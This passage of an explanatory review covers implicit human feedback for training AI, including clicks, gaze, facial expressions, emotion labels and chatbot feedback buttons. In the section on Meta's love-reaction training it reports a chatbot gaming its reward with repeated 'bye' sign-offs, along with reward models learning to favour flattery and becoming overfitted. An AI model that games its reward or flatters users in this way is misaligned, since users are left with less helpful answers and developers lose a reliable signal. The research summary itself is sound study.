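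Clicks also depend on the quality of the other results. When the list was reversed, people clicked on results that the judges considered less relevant. A click may therefore mean only that the alternatives looked worse, just as the winning answer in a chatbot comparison can still be bad.

Joachims and colleagues concluded that clicks are more useful as comparisons. If somebody skips the second result and clicks the third, they probably looked at both and preferred the third. In the first study, preferences inferred this way matched the judges' 80.8% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. The rule worked about as well with swapped and reversed lists. It also avoids much of the trust bias, because it counts only clicks that go against the ranking.

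Another rule, that people prefer a clicked result to the one just below it, matched the judges even more often, 84.1% of the time. But always clicking the first result would have scored 62.4%, and the rule's accuracy fell to 70.0% when the list was reversed. A follow-up by Joachims (2007) found that relative preferences also hold between results from successive rewordings of a search.

These were small studies of students looking up facts, so the percentages may not apply to matters of taste. But layout also affects how people read chatbot answers. When Chang and colleagues showed two answers side by side, readers focused on the opening words of the right-hand answer, but on the end of the first line and the start of the next few in the left-hand one.

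### What a long look means

Well before chatbots, researchers disagreed about what viewing time shows. In the studies that Joachims and colleagues review, Morita and Shinoda found that people spent longer on news stories that interested them, and Claypool and colleagues found that reading time predicted relevance in web browsing. But Kelly and Belkin found that reading time did not indicate relevance in search, because it varied too much between people and tasks.

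For pictures, a longer look is only weak evidence of preference. Papadopoulos and colleagues showed 30 people 60 pairs of AI-generated images each and had them choose one image from each pair. People looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds on average and the other for 2.13. Where they looked last predicted the choice 76% of the time, but this is of limited use, since gaze shifted to the chosen image only about a second before they pressed the key. Without the last fixation, gaze predicted 68% of choices.

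Text can show the opposite pattern. In the OASST-ETC study, 24 people read pairs of chatbot answers and spent longer per word on those the original dataset had labelled as worse. Word length doesn't explain the result, because the preferred answers contained longer words, which usually take more time to read. Confusing or awkward writing might, because reading researchers treat repeated looks at a word partly as a sign that the reader is resolving an ambiguity. The effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the labels didn't reflect the readers' own choices.

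Chang and colleagues, by contrast, report that people tend to spend more time on answers they like and to read further through them. Both findings can be true. Suppose somebody reads a good 100-word answer at half a second per word and a muddled 40-word answer at 0.6 seconds per word. The good answer takes less time per word but more time in total, 50 seconds compared with 24. A developer who rewards total time will therefore favour long answers, and rewarding time per word instead may favour confusing ones.

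Some systems treat gaze as a sign of difficulty. *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026) tested an assistant that used eye movements to work out where readers needed help. Participants rated its analysis as more accurate than one made without gaze data. Of 36 participants, 23 preferred its summary, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance more than one time in ten. The advantage in rated accuracy disappeared for difficult paragraphs, probably because the text alone is enough to predict where readers will struggle.

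Indecision also affects gaze. In the image study, people switched between the pictures 0.38 times a second when their confidence in their choice was low and 0.31 times when it was high. Curiosity is harder to separate from liking, since someone may stare at a strange picture without wanting to see more like it. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), who propose basing recommendation systems on language models, argue that pauses, like clicks, reveal what people choose in the moment, not what they would choose with better information and more self-control.

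### Does gaze improve reward models?

*The Pupil Becomes the Master* (Kiegeland, 2024) proposed using eye tracking as feedback for tuning language models. Recording readers' gaze is expensive, so several later projects have used software that predicts it from the text. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) introduced GazeReward, which gives a reward model the text along with the predicted looking time for each word, and sometimes other measures. The study compared GazeReward with the same reward model without gaze. Chang and colleagues instead used gaze and mouse movements recorded over 695 comparisons.

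| Test | Text only | With attention data |
|---|---|---|
| GazeReward, OASST1 (three base models) | 65.5–66.3% | 70.2–71.5% |
| GazeReward, HelpSteer2 (three base models) | 53.3–54.7% | 58.7–62.4% |
| Chang and colleagues, gaze | 55.5% | 60.9% |
| Chang and colleagues, mouse | 55.5% | 62.7% |
| Chang and colleagues, gaze and mouse | 55.5% | 64.2% |

The figures show how often each model predicted the preferred answer. GazeReward beats its text-only baseline, but the table gives the best of three to six GazeReward versions for each base model, and the test sets contained only 416 and 364 pairs. The largest reported gain, more than 40% on a separate benchmark, is less impressive than it sounds because the text-only model scored 41.2% there, which is below chance. The best gaze version scored 60.5%.

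It is also unclear why predicted gaze helps. Because software calculates it from the text, it contains no information about how a particular reader reacted. It could help a reward model with little training data by pointing it to useful features of the text. But the OASST-ETC study suggests that predicted gaze misses some of what real gaze shows. With one of the two prediction models that GazeReward uses, the difference in looking time between better and worse answers was smaller than it was for real readers. For pairs with unanimous annotations, the predictions showed no significant difference, although real readers did show one.

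Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, tried to make predicted gaze more realistic. People take in some text on either side of the word they are looking at, mostly to the right in English. Lee and colleagues therefore shared each word's looking time with its neighbours, giving a word d places away a weight proportional to

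e^(−d²/(2σ²)),

with a separate σ for each side. On OASST1, the model learned an average σ of 0.80 on the left and 3.47 on the right, so the next word to the left got 46% of the central word's weight and the next word to the right got 96%.

This raised accuracy to 74.8%, but the 69.2% baseline was GazeReward, not text alone. The resemblance to human reading seems to matter little. Using the same σ on both sides still gave 74.2%, and on HelpSteer2 the learned spread was wider on the left, the opposite of how people read. The improvement may come mostly from smoothing out noisy predictions.

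Other research reports smaller or narrower benefits. *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling* (Galliamov, Titov and Pershin, 2025) found that predicted gaze made training faster, with the same or slightly better performance. *AlEYEgnment* (Bondar, 2025) reports gains in judging whether sentences are grammatical, a different task from judging whether people like them.

Recorded gaze does contain information about the individual reader, so Chang and colleagues' study is a more direct test. However, they chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested on, which tends to inflate accuracy. Accuracy was 64.2% with those 50 features and 60.7% with all the features. The text-only baseline was also a different kind of model, and it reached 59.0% when the researchers added the attention features to it.

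Gaze no longer helped when Chang and colleagues used the predicted preferences to train eight small chatbots. Answers, scored by a language model on a ten-point scale, improved by 0.11 points with gaze, 0.12 with text alone and 0.35 with mouse movements. Combining gaze and mouse gave only 0.19, possibly because the model had learned from errors in the webcam data. Mouse movements are most informative for long answers, because people have to scroll to keep reading.

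Training on the workers' stated choices also improved answers by only 0.11 points. Chang and colleagues think this is because those labels had no confidence score, so the training method couldn't give more weight to the clearer ones. If so, some of the advantage of mouse data may come from this weighting.

### Marking the part that matters

Marks can show the reason for a choice, which the stored choice leaves out. If somebody rejects the long answer about the wool jumper and highlights the words "wash in hot water", the model doesn't need other comparisons to determine whether the problem was the length, the headings or the advice. In a simple model that adds up the effects of features, the number of comparisons needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. Narrowing 100 possible features to ten could therefore reduce the comparisons needed by about nine-tenths, provided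 the mark points to the right features.

Sarch and colleagues ran a related test using recorded gaze instead of deliberate marks. They gave a large AI model each picture and question, along with the places where a person had looked, and the model wrote out reasoning that referred to points in the picture. A smaller model then learned to imitate this reasoning, using training data from 6,411 recordings. In a second stage, which used no gaze data, the smaller model practised on other questions and received rewards mainly for correct answers.

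| How the reasoning used gaze | Accuracy after imitation | Accuracy after practice |
|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 64.2% | 68.8% |
| Every fixation | 55.9% | 65.3% |
| Every fixation, taken from other examples | 55.8% | not tested |
| Selected fixations only | 62.8% | 67.3% |
| Gaze as a hint, with other points allowed | 65.3% | 68.8% |

Copying every fixation made the model less accurate and worked no better than copying fixations from unrelated examples. People look back at things they have forgotten and check things they then reject, and a model doesn't need to repeat all of this. Using gaze as a loose hint gave a small advantage at first, but none after practice. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that gaze reduces the number of answer labels a model needs.

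Training with gaze as a hint did make the model's reasoning easier to compare with a person's. After practice, the points the model referred to matched human gaze better (1.15 bits per fixation) than when it had trained without gaze (0.99). Deliberate marks might be more useful than gaze, because people have already left out the irrelevant places they looked at.

### Why attention makes a poor target

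A chatbot trained to hold people's gaze could succeed by writing longer or more confusing answers, and a search engine could draw people's gaze to a result by moving it to the top. Papadopoulos and colleagues also cite evidence that looking at something can influence whether people come to prefer it, so a system that directs people's eyes might partly create the preferences it seems to detect.

A safer approach is to keep the person's choice as the target and use attention to decide how much to trust it. For example, frequent looking back and forth between two options could identify choices that need a second opinion. In the image study, the number of these switches distinguished confident from uncertain choices with 66% accuracy, compared with 55% for always guessing "uncertain", so this check would miss many doubtful labels. Scrolling is easier to track because it needs no camera. If an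 annotator never scrolled to the end of an answer, their choice can't reflect what it said there.

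## Can observers read feelings from faces, voices and text?

Data on attention show where people looked, but not whether they liked what they saw. Facial expressions, tone of voice and wording might reveal that without anyone having to ask. Recording what a face did is easily confused with naming the feeling behind it. Trained coders agree fairly well about movements, but labels for feelings are less dependable because observers can agree with one another and still disagree with the person being observed.

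### Describing a face

The main scheme for recording facial movements is the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It breaks expressions down into 44 action units, each linked to a muscle or group of muscles. For example, action unit 1 raises the inner eyebrows and action unit 4 lowers the eyebrows. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review of the evidence on faces and emotion, stresses that the system is purely descriptive, so a coder who records a lowered brow isn't judging whether the person is angry.

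Coders of facial movements need about 100 hours of training and must reach 0.70 agreement with experts to qualify. Skiendziel, Rösch and Schultheiss (2019), in *Assessing the convergent validity between the automated emotion recognition software Noldus FaceReader*, report agreement of 0.83 between two certified coders on 50 still pictures. They add that kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is usually above 0.60, even for spontaneous expressions. Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, tested 15 certified coders on video and dropped three who scored below 0.60. The 11 who did the work averaged 0.75 on whether a movement occurred. The researchers didn't calculate agreement on how movements unfolded over time, and they say such agreement is very hard to achieve.

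Coding the facial movements in a minute of video by hand can take two hours, so developers would need software. According to Barrett and colleagues, programs match expert coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed, front-facing pictures. In a 2017 competition using everyday photographs, accuracy was below 83%. Even that overstates how well the programs detect movements, because most movements are absent from most faces and every correct "absent" counts towards accuracy. The F1 score, which ignores correct "absent" labels, was below 0.65 out of 1. Current programs probably do better.

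Some software labels facial expressions directly with emotions. Skiendziel and colleagues found that FaceReader 7, a commercial program, correctly classified 80% of expressions on average. Participants had copied these expressions from reference photographs, repeating each one until the experimenters were satisfied, and a classification counted as correct if it matched the pose. The program can therefore recognise textbook expressions, but the test did not measure what participants felt.

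### Rating emotion from moment to moment

Annotators can label feelings with words such as "anger", or rate them on two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). Irritation and boredom are both unpleasant, but irritation has higher arousal. For recordings, annotators often move a slider while they watch or listen, which produces a rating for every moment.

Annotators typically move the slider a few seconds late because they have to notice a change, interpret it and move their hand. Suppose a user's face falls at second 10 and the annotator moves the slider at second 13. A model trained on the raw ratings will learn to label the unhappy face at seconds 10 to 12 as pleased. Researchers can shift the ratings back by three seconds, but the right shift varies between annotators and between events. Averaging the ratings of an annotator who is two seconds late with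 those of one who is four seconds late turns a sudden change into a gradual one. Systems that learn from people's own reactions face the same difficulty, and Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, point out that people also react early to events they see coming.

Some annotators also give consistently higher scores than others, even when they put the moments in the same order. Some researchers therefore argue for ranking moments instead of scoring them. If people judge each feeling against the ones just before it, a comparison such as "tenser than a minute ago" has a fixed meaning that a score of 5 lacks.

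Ranking has drawbacks, though. Comparing every pair of 60 moments takes 1,770 judgements, unless researchers work out the order from slider ratings. A ranking also doesn't show how large a change was or correct mistakes that all the annotators share. Comparing chatbot answers had no clear advantage over scoring them, so the benefit is worth checking for each kind of recording.

### How often does the expected face appear?

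According to basic-emotion theory, which Ekman championed, certain emotions have typical facial expressions, such as a scowl for anger. Under this theory, the link can vary somewhat but should be strong enough for others to infer the emotion from the face. This requires the expression to appear often when the emotion is present, which researchers in this field call reliability, and rarely when it is absent, which they call specificity. Reliability in this sense is different from getting the same label twice.

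Barrett and colleagues conclude that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but not consistently enough for anyone to diagnose an emotion from a face. The main figures come from meta-analyses by Durán and Fernández-Dols. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) summarises these as covering 76 studies and 4,487 people, with an average correlation of 0.31 between an emotion and its predicted face, which appeared in 22% of cases. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) reports almost the same figures, 0.30 and 23%, but the predicted face appeared in only 13% of cases in studies that used the Facial Action Coding System (FACS) and required the full expression.

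A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. It calculates that the association is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and argues that it would be larger if the analysis had included some relevant studies that it left out, such as those that compared each person with themselves. The two sides largely agree about the numbers but disagree about what counts as a large effect. A LessWrong post, *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, similarly argues that the two psychologists disagree much less than they seem to think.

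A correlation of 0.31 is too weak to label one person's emotion at one moment. Its square is about 0.10, so facial expressions account for roughly a tenth of the variation in the measured emotion. That may still be enough to show that one large group enjoyed a film more than another.

Le Mau and colleagues looked at the problem from another angle, using 604 published photographs of professional actors. Each actor was responding to a detailed scenario, such as a biker leaving a bar just as a Porsche backs into his Harley. One group of people rated the scenarios for 13 emotions, and FACS coders recorded the faces. The researchers then compared each pose with the predicted face:

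match = 2 × shared action units / (units in the pose + units in the predicted face).

If a pose has five active units and shares two of them with a predicted face that has four, the match scores 4/9, or 0.44. The researchers call a score of 0.4 moderate. The median match reached that level only for fear, happiness, surprise and awe, and there were only two awe scenarios. More intense scenarios didn't produce better matches. Actors scowled in about 30% of anger scenarios, and about half of all scowls came from scenarios that weren't about anger.

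If half of all scowls mean anger, a scowl may seem quite informative, but anger was the most common emotion in the set, with 128 scenarios. Scowls in 30% of them would make about 38. Another 38 among the remaining 476 scenarios would be a rate of 8%. If those rates also applied to chatbot users who were angry 5% of the time, the chance that a scowl meant anger would be

(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.08) ≈ 0.16.

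If a system read every scowl as anger, it would be wrong about five times in six. The rates behind this estimate come from photographs of acted expressions, so they may be wrong for real users, but the same problem will arise with any fairly rare emotion.

### Explanations for the gap

Basic-emotion researchers attribute the weak link partly to display rules, the social conventions about which feelings to show. These rules might lead someone to hide their anger from a manager. Other explanations include deliberate control of emotions, differences in people's facial muscles and measurement errors.

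If display rules are the main reason, faces should match feelings better when people have little need to hide what they feel. The evidence is mixed. In *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions*, a study of competitive tennis, the intensity of players' feelings and expressions correlated at 0.58 after won points and 0.64 after lost ones. After won points, each one-point rise in reported intensity also nearly doubled the odds that both outside coders noticed a positive expression. But in *Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context*, where people watched films and display rules should have mattered less, reported feelings predicted only three of 20 facial movements. That study had about 30 participants and could easily have missed weaker links. In a larger study, *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported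 emotions*, 148 people watched videos, and their expressions and reported feelings correlated at 0.43 for joy and 0.28 for anxiety.

Another explanation is that researchers have focused too much on the face. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Keltner and Cordaro defend basic-emotion theory but accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression. They think people also express emotions through gaze, voice, posture and touch, and that how an expression unfolds matters. In a study that Bownds (2020) excerpts, Cowen and colleagues used neural networks to find 16 types of expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries. Each type tended to occur in particular contexts, such as weddings or sports, and 70% of this pattern held across 12 world regions. This is good evidence that facial expressions follow regular patterns, but the videos don't record what people felt.

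Appraisal theorists such as Scherer think that people evaluate an event in stages, including whether it is new, whether it is pleasant, whether it gets in their way and whether they can cope with it, and that each result moves particular parts of the face. In this theory, an emotion has no single expression, and two frightened people may look different if only one of them sees a way out. Scherer and colleagues found that 20 actors used many of the predicted movements, and that observers relied on very similar ones to guess the emotion. However, the theory is hard to refute because it lists 14 possible action units for fear alone.

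All sides accept that context matters. *Context Reconsidered* includes a close-up of the tennis player Serena Williams that viewers read differently once they learn that she has just beaten her sister Venus at the US Open. Le Mau and colleagues had people rate the actors' faces with and without the scenarios. Ratings of a face together with its scenario had a median correlation of 0.84 with ratings of the scenario alone, and 0.66 with ratings of the face alone. So giving annotators more context might improve their labels, but mostly because they would be labelling the situation. Such labels would add little if the developer already knew the situation, for example that the chatbot had deleted someone's essay, and could infer from it that the person was upset.

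### When observers agree but the person doesn't

If ten annotators mistake a polite smile for happiness, they agree perfectly but are all wrong. Barrett and colleagues warn that researchers often describe this sort of agreement as accuracy.

Scherer and colleagues describe an airport study in which Scherer and Ceschi asked 110 passengers who had just reported lost luggage to rate their own mood. The agents who had served them also rated the passengers' mood, and judges later watched video of 40 of the conversations. Smiles of the kind that specialists consider genuine correlated strongly with how good-humoured the passengers seemed to the agents and judges, but only weakly with the passengers' own ratings.

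Self-reports can be wrong too. Barrett and colleagues note that people may be unaware of an emotion or unable to put it into words. No physical measurement can settle what someone feels. Blood pressure, for example, may rise, fall or stay the same when somebody is angry. A mismatch between an observer's label and a self-report therefore doesn't prove the observer wrong, but it does mean that a model trained on observers' labels is learning how people appear to feel, which may differ from how they actually feel.

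*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compared the two kinds of label on the same speech recordings. It measured agreement with the concordance correlation, which is 1 only if two sets of ratings have the same values, not just the same pattern.

| Recordings | When speakers rated themselves | Agreement on valence | Agreement on arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
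| IEMOCAP, acted conversations | After watching the recording | 0.781 | 0.561 |
| MuSE, unscripted monologues, rated by observers in short segments | Straight after speaking | 0.299 | −0.039 |
| MuSE, observers' ratings averaged over each monologue | Straight after speaking | 0.350 | −0.179 |

El-Tawil and colleagues think IEMOCAP does better because its speakers rated themselves while looking back at the recording, as observers would. Acting probably also helps, since actors try to make feelings visible. In the unscripted recordings, observers could partly tell whether speakers felt good or bad, but not how excited they felt.

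Models show the same gap. One trained on observers' ratings of podcasts used the sound of MuSE recordings to predict observers' arousal ratings fairly well (0.48), but it barely matched the speakers' own ratings (0.03). Two models that used transcripts scored 0.62 and 0.64 against observers' valence ratings, but about 0.31 against the speakers' own. Testing these models only against observers' ratings would greatly overstate how well they predict speakers' ratings of their own feelings.

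The researchers also found that predictions improved when speakers talked about things that mattered to them. A language model scored the personal significance of each recording from 1 to 5 and also predicted its valence. The match between its valence predictions and speakers' self-reports was 0.8 for MuSE recordings scored 5, and near zero for those scored 1 or 2. Part of this difference may arise because the model gave high scores to people who said outright how they felt. The researchers checked only a tenth of the scores, and only for obvious errors.

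Feelings are no easier to read from text. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people to share 729 of their own social media posts and label the emotions in each, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six outsiders and five AI models also labelled each post. Agreement between the outsiders and the writers, measured by kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion.

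| Labeller | Share of labels that the author had also chosen | Share of the author's labels found |
|---|---|---|
| People of similar age, gender and race to the author | 38% | 29% |
| People who differed on at least two of these | 36% | 24% |
| AI models | 38% | 50% |

The AI models found more of the authors' emotions, but their individual labels were no more likely to be right than those from people similar to the author. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better. The authors' own labels may differ from what they felt when writing, because they labelled posts up to a year old and were asked which emotions the post expressed.

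Outside readers of customer service chats sometimes miss a customer's annoyance. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared participants' own labels for their chat messages with those of three annotators. In one typical mismatch, the writer reported annoyance but the message looked neutral to the annotators. The annotators also saw desire in some messages that the writers called neutral. A system that relied on the annotators' labels would treat some annoyed customers as content.

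### Training on reactions

A system can learn from faces without naming emotions, by learning which facial movements accompany good and bad results. In EMPATHIC, Cui and colleagues had 17 people watch a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's score, so the researchers knew which results the viewers wanted, which is rare in preference data. The researchers told viewers only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

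Six of the researchers first tried to rank the three events from best to worst by watching the viewers' faces alongside a disguised version of the game. On average they put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The best researcher got 78% right, and one did worse than chance. A neural network that used facial movements and head motion also did better than guessing on new recordings of the same viewers.

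In a live trial with ten new people, the taxi adjusted its driving to their reactions and did better than random driving in nine sessions. The network also worked on reactions to a robot sorting rubbish. When the researchers averaged reactions across viewers to rank the robot's attempts, the result had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking, where guessing would give 0. All these tests used random choice as the baseline, so they can't show how reading faces compares with giving people a button.

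In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), visitors to an Amsterdam science museum trained a character in a Mario game by pressing keys for good and bad behaviour while a camera filmed them. The study collected usable data from 498 people. A neural network predicted from two seconds of video whether each keypress was positive or negative. Random guessing was right about half the time.

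| What the researchers told or showed people | Accuracy from faces |
|---|---|
| Use the keys | 66% |
| Use the keys and facial expressions | 70% |
| Use the keys, with a leaderboard of friends and family | 73% |
| Use the keys and facial expressions, with the leaderboard | 78% |

When people thought the system was using their expressions, they exaggerated them, so the higher figures partly measure deliberate signals. The network was also given only the moments around a keypress, when people were almost certainly reacting to the game. It wouldn't have that advantage in everyday use.

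The researchers replayed the recorded games with the network's guesses in place of the keypresses, so no character learned from live faces. In the first three groups, this worked only a little better than random feedback. In the fourth, the character scored around 10, about half the score of around 20 it reached when it learned from the true positive and negative labels, though the researchers describe these results as close.

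Taste is harder because there is no game score to check against. In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) showed people drawings by an AI model called Sketch RNN while software measured the viewers' expressions through a webcam. In a pilot with seven people, smiles correlated with higher ratings (0.55 to 0.58) and signs of concentration with lower ones (−0.58). The researchers then used 28 people's reactions to 334 drawings to steer the model towards drawings that produced smiles and away from those that produced frowns. In a blind test, people preferred the steered model's drawings to the original model's 62% of the time (2,843 times to 1,770).

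This is the most encouraging of the three results because people's stated choices confirmed the improvement. But viewers also smiled at scribbles, at the idea of an AI drawing and at their own faces on the screen, and they looked sadder as they saw more drawings. The new model drew cats with larger, smiling faces, which may make the drawings better or may just make people smile back. Jaques and colleagues suggest that an AI motivated by people's expressions of satisfaction would be less likely to act against their interests. That depends on whether the expressions still reflect satisfaction once a system is working to produce them, which a small experiment with sketches can't test.

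Some newer work uses brain signals instead of facial expressions. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) converted people's neural responses into rewards for a simulated robot arm that moved objects around obstacles. The arm learned significantly better than with a sparse reward, which gives little feedback along the way, and about as well as with a dense reward that programmers had written to give frequent feedback. Brain signals may avoid the problem of polite smiles, but they require special equipment. The task also had a known goal, so the result doesn't show whether brain signals can reveal what somebody likes.

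### The EU's limits at work and in education

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble justifies the ban partly by citing serious concerns about the scientific basis of such systems, because emotional expression varies across cultures and situations, and even within one person. It lists shortcomings in reliability, specificity and generalisability, which are also the criteria in Barrett and colleagues' review. The preamble adds that employers and schools have power over the people being assessed, so the systems could lead to unfair treatment.

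The ban could affect preference learning directly, because paid annotation is work. A company in the EU that filmed its annotators to infer whether a chatbot's answers pleased or annoyed them would probably violate it. The European Commission's guidelines interpret the ban as covering biometric data, such as faces and voices, but not written text. Companies can therefore still infer employees' emotions from what they type, although outsiders' labels for the emotions in a text often don't match the writer's own either.

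## How far can users' own reports of satisfaction be trusted?

When a user presses thumbs-up, nobody has to guess from a face or a transcript whether the answer pleased them. Outsiders are not very good at guessing this. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two annotators read the same pairs of conversations and chose which one in each pair the user would find more satisfying, or called it a tie. They agreed 47.4% of the time (kappa 0.189). In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) found that outsiders' satisfaction ratings were only moderately reliable, even when several raters' scores were combined. The raters also tended to form one overall impression and score many other qualities to match.

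Outsiders can also agree about satisfaction even when their ratings don't reflect whether the system did its job. In *GAUGE* (2026), three people rated satisfaction in 150 conversations between AI agents and simulated customers, and their ratings largely agreed (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79). But the agent had failed at the task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfactory, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate in the whole sample.

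A button at least asks the right person. However, most users never press it, so the results depend on who does, when and why.

### Who presses the button

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's own developers use. The 372 developers in the sample sent about 36,000 messages but rated only about 200 answers (0.6%), in 2% of conversations. Nam and colleagues think developers rarely rate answers because they have too little reason to interrupt their work.

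Developers expressed feelings in their next message much more often. A language model labelled about 8% of messages as positive or negative, with roughly seven negative messages for every positive one. Its labels matched the researchers' in 75% of the cases they checked. But praise doesn't always mean satisfaction, since some users praise a chatbot to coax it into breaking its rules.

A low response rate wouldn't matter much if the people who responded were typical. Suppose a chatbot pleases 70% of its users and disappoints the rest. Pleased users press thumbs-up 0.4% of the time, and disappointed users press thumbs-down 1.2% of the time. Out of 100,000 answers, the developer gets 280 thumbs-up and 360 thumbs-down, so 44% of the ratings are positive even though 70% of users were pleased.

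The developer can still use these ratings to compare models, as long as people's rating habits stay the same. A model that pleased 80% of users instead of 70% would raise the share of ratings that are positive from 44% to 57%. But a chattier model might please the same 70% and make them more likely to press the button. If they pressed it 0.6% of the time instead of 0.4%, the positive share would still rise, from 44% to 54%.

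### Training a chatbot on love reactions

The most detailed account of training on feedback buttons comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the "love" reaction, a heart emoji that people can add to a Meta AI chatbot message by holding a finger on it. About 0.1% of messages get one. Users often give it to end a conversation warmly, and it is most common in chats about companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

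The researchers chose this signal partly because it was linked to people coming back. New users who loved a 10 percentage point higher share of messages on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same increase in thumbs-up was linked to 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down to 7% lower odds. These differences are small. If 30% of users normally return, 8% higher odds would raise that to about 32%. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but someone who already likes it may be more likely both to send hearts and to return. Returning is also a measure of engagement and doesn't show that users got something of value.

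Han and colleagues then trained a reward model on a million examples, a tenth of which had received a love reaction. They labelled all the others 0, including any that had pleased a user who didn't react. The model therefore learned what makes people send a love reaction, which is narrower than what satisfies them. It scored a message with a love reaction higher than one without 85% of the time.

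It predicted very well how whole chatbots would do. The researchers used it to score ten versions of the chatbot, none trained directly for love reactions, on their answers to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in love reactions when real users tried the versions. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 is high.

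Next, they trained three versions that differed only in how much weight their training gave to predicted love reactions. All three also had rewards for helpfulness and safety, based on annotators' judgements. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight on love | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted love score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
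| Change in real love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users did send more hearts, as the reward model predicted. The rate rose 28%, from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million messages. But the version that achieved this was less helpful and somewhat less safe, although the paper's introduction says helpfulness and safety were maintained.

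Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 16%, but that percentage has no clear meaning because only the differences between helpfulness scores matter. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the original chatbot's answer about 56% of the time.

The most heavily trained version also overused sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and sometimes said goodbye in several messages in a row, especially when the user's message was unclear. Even the version with the smaller weight on love answered one greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, so this is a clear case of reward hacking. Both versions trained on love reactions ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often as the original.

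However, the goodbyes probably explain little of the 28% rise. If messages with "bye" still attracted twice the average number of hearts, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase total hearts by only about 2%. Most of the rise presumably came from the generally more cheerful tone, which is harder to call a fault. It was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where people may well want warmth. But the reward model distinguished true answers from false ones poorly, so it couldn't be used to check whether a warm answer was also correct.

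Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. That should allow a goodbye when the user is leaving and discourage one when they have just arrived.

### What a thumbs-up gets attached to

A later Meta project tried several signals and decided not to train on any of them directly. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They experimented with predicting whether a user would continue the chat within ten minutes, send a heart, press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write feedback. They found four biases:

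- Users often skip the button when the chatbot asks a clarifying question, then press thumbs-up on the final answer. A model trained on these labels prefers long answers to useful questions.
- Thumbs-up tend to come at the end of a chat, when people and chatbots exchange thanks and compliments. The model learns to reward flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative labels differs between tasks, such as romantic role-play and making images. The model can predict the label from the task without assessing the answer.
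- A user's mood earlier in the chat affects the label. The model gives too much weight to that mood and too little to the quality of the latest answer.

The first two biases push a chatbot towards particular kinds of answers. The other two are less harmful when the developer compares several answers to the same message, because all the answers share the same task and earlier conversation. A score that depended only on the task and the mood would be the same for every answer, so it would teach the chatbot nothing unless the chatbot could influence one of them, for example by steering a chat towards romance.

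Nie and colleagues also cite the failure of version 12 as a reason not to train directly on users' signals. This version raised the share of days on which people used the characters by a negligible 0.05%, and active users chatted 2.9% less. Seven of the eight versions released to the public improved engagement.

Version 12 may not show much about thumbs. The main reward throughout the project came from trained annotators, who compared answers for how engaging they were. Predicted user reactions were secondary, and Nie and colleagues never say that version 12 was trained directly on thumbs. They concluded that it had overfitted the reward model. Its answers scored higher than the previous version's on the annotator-trained reward model 70.7% of the time for prompts from real users, but only 43.7% of the time for prompts from internal testers. So annotators' labels can also fail when a developer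 optimises a model too hard against them.

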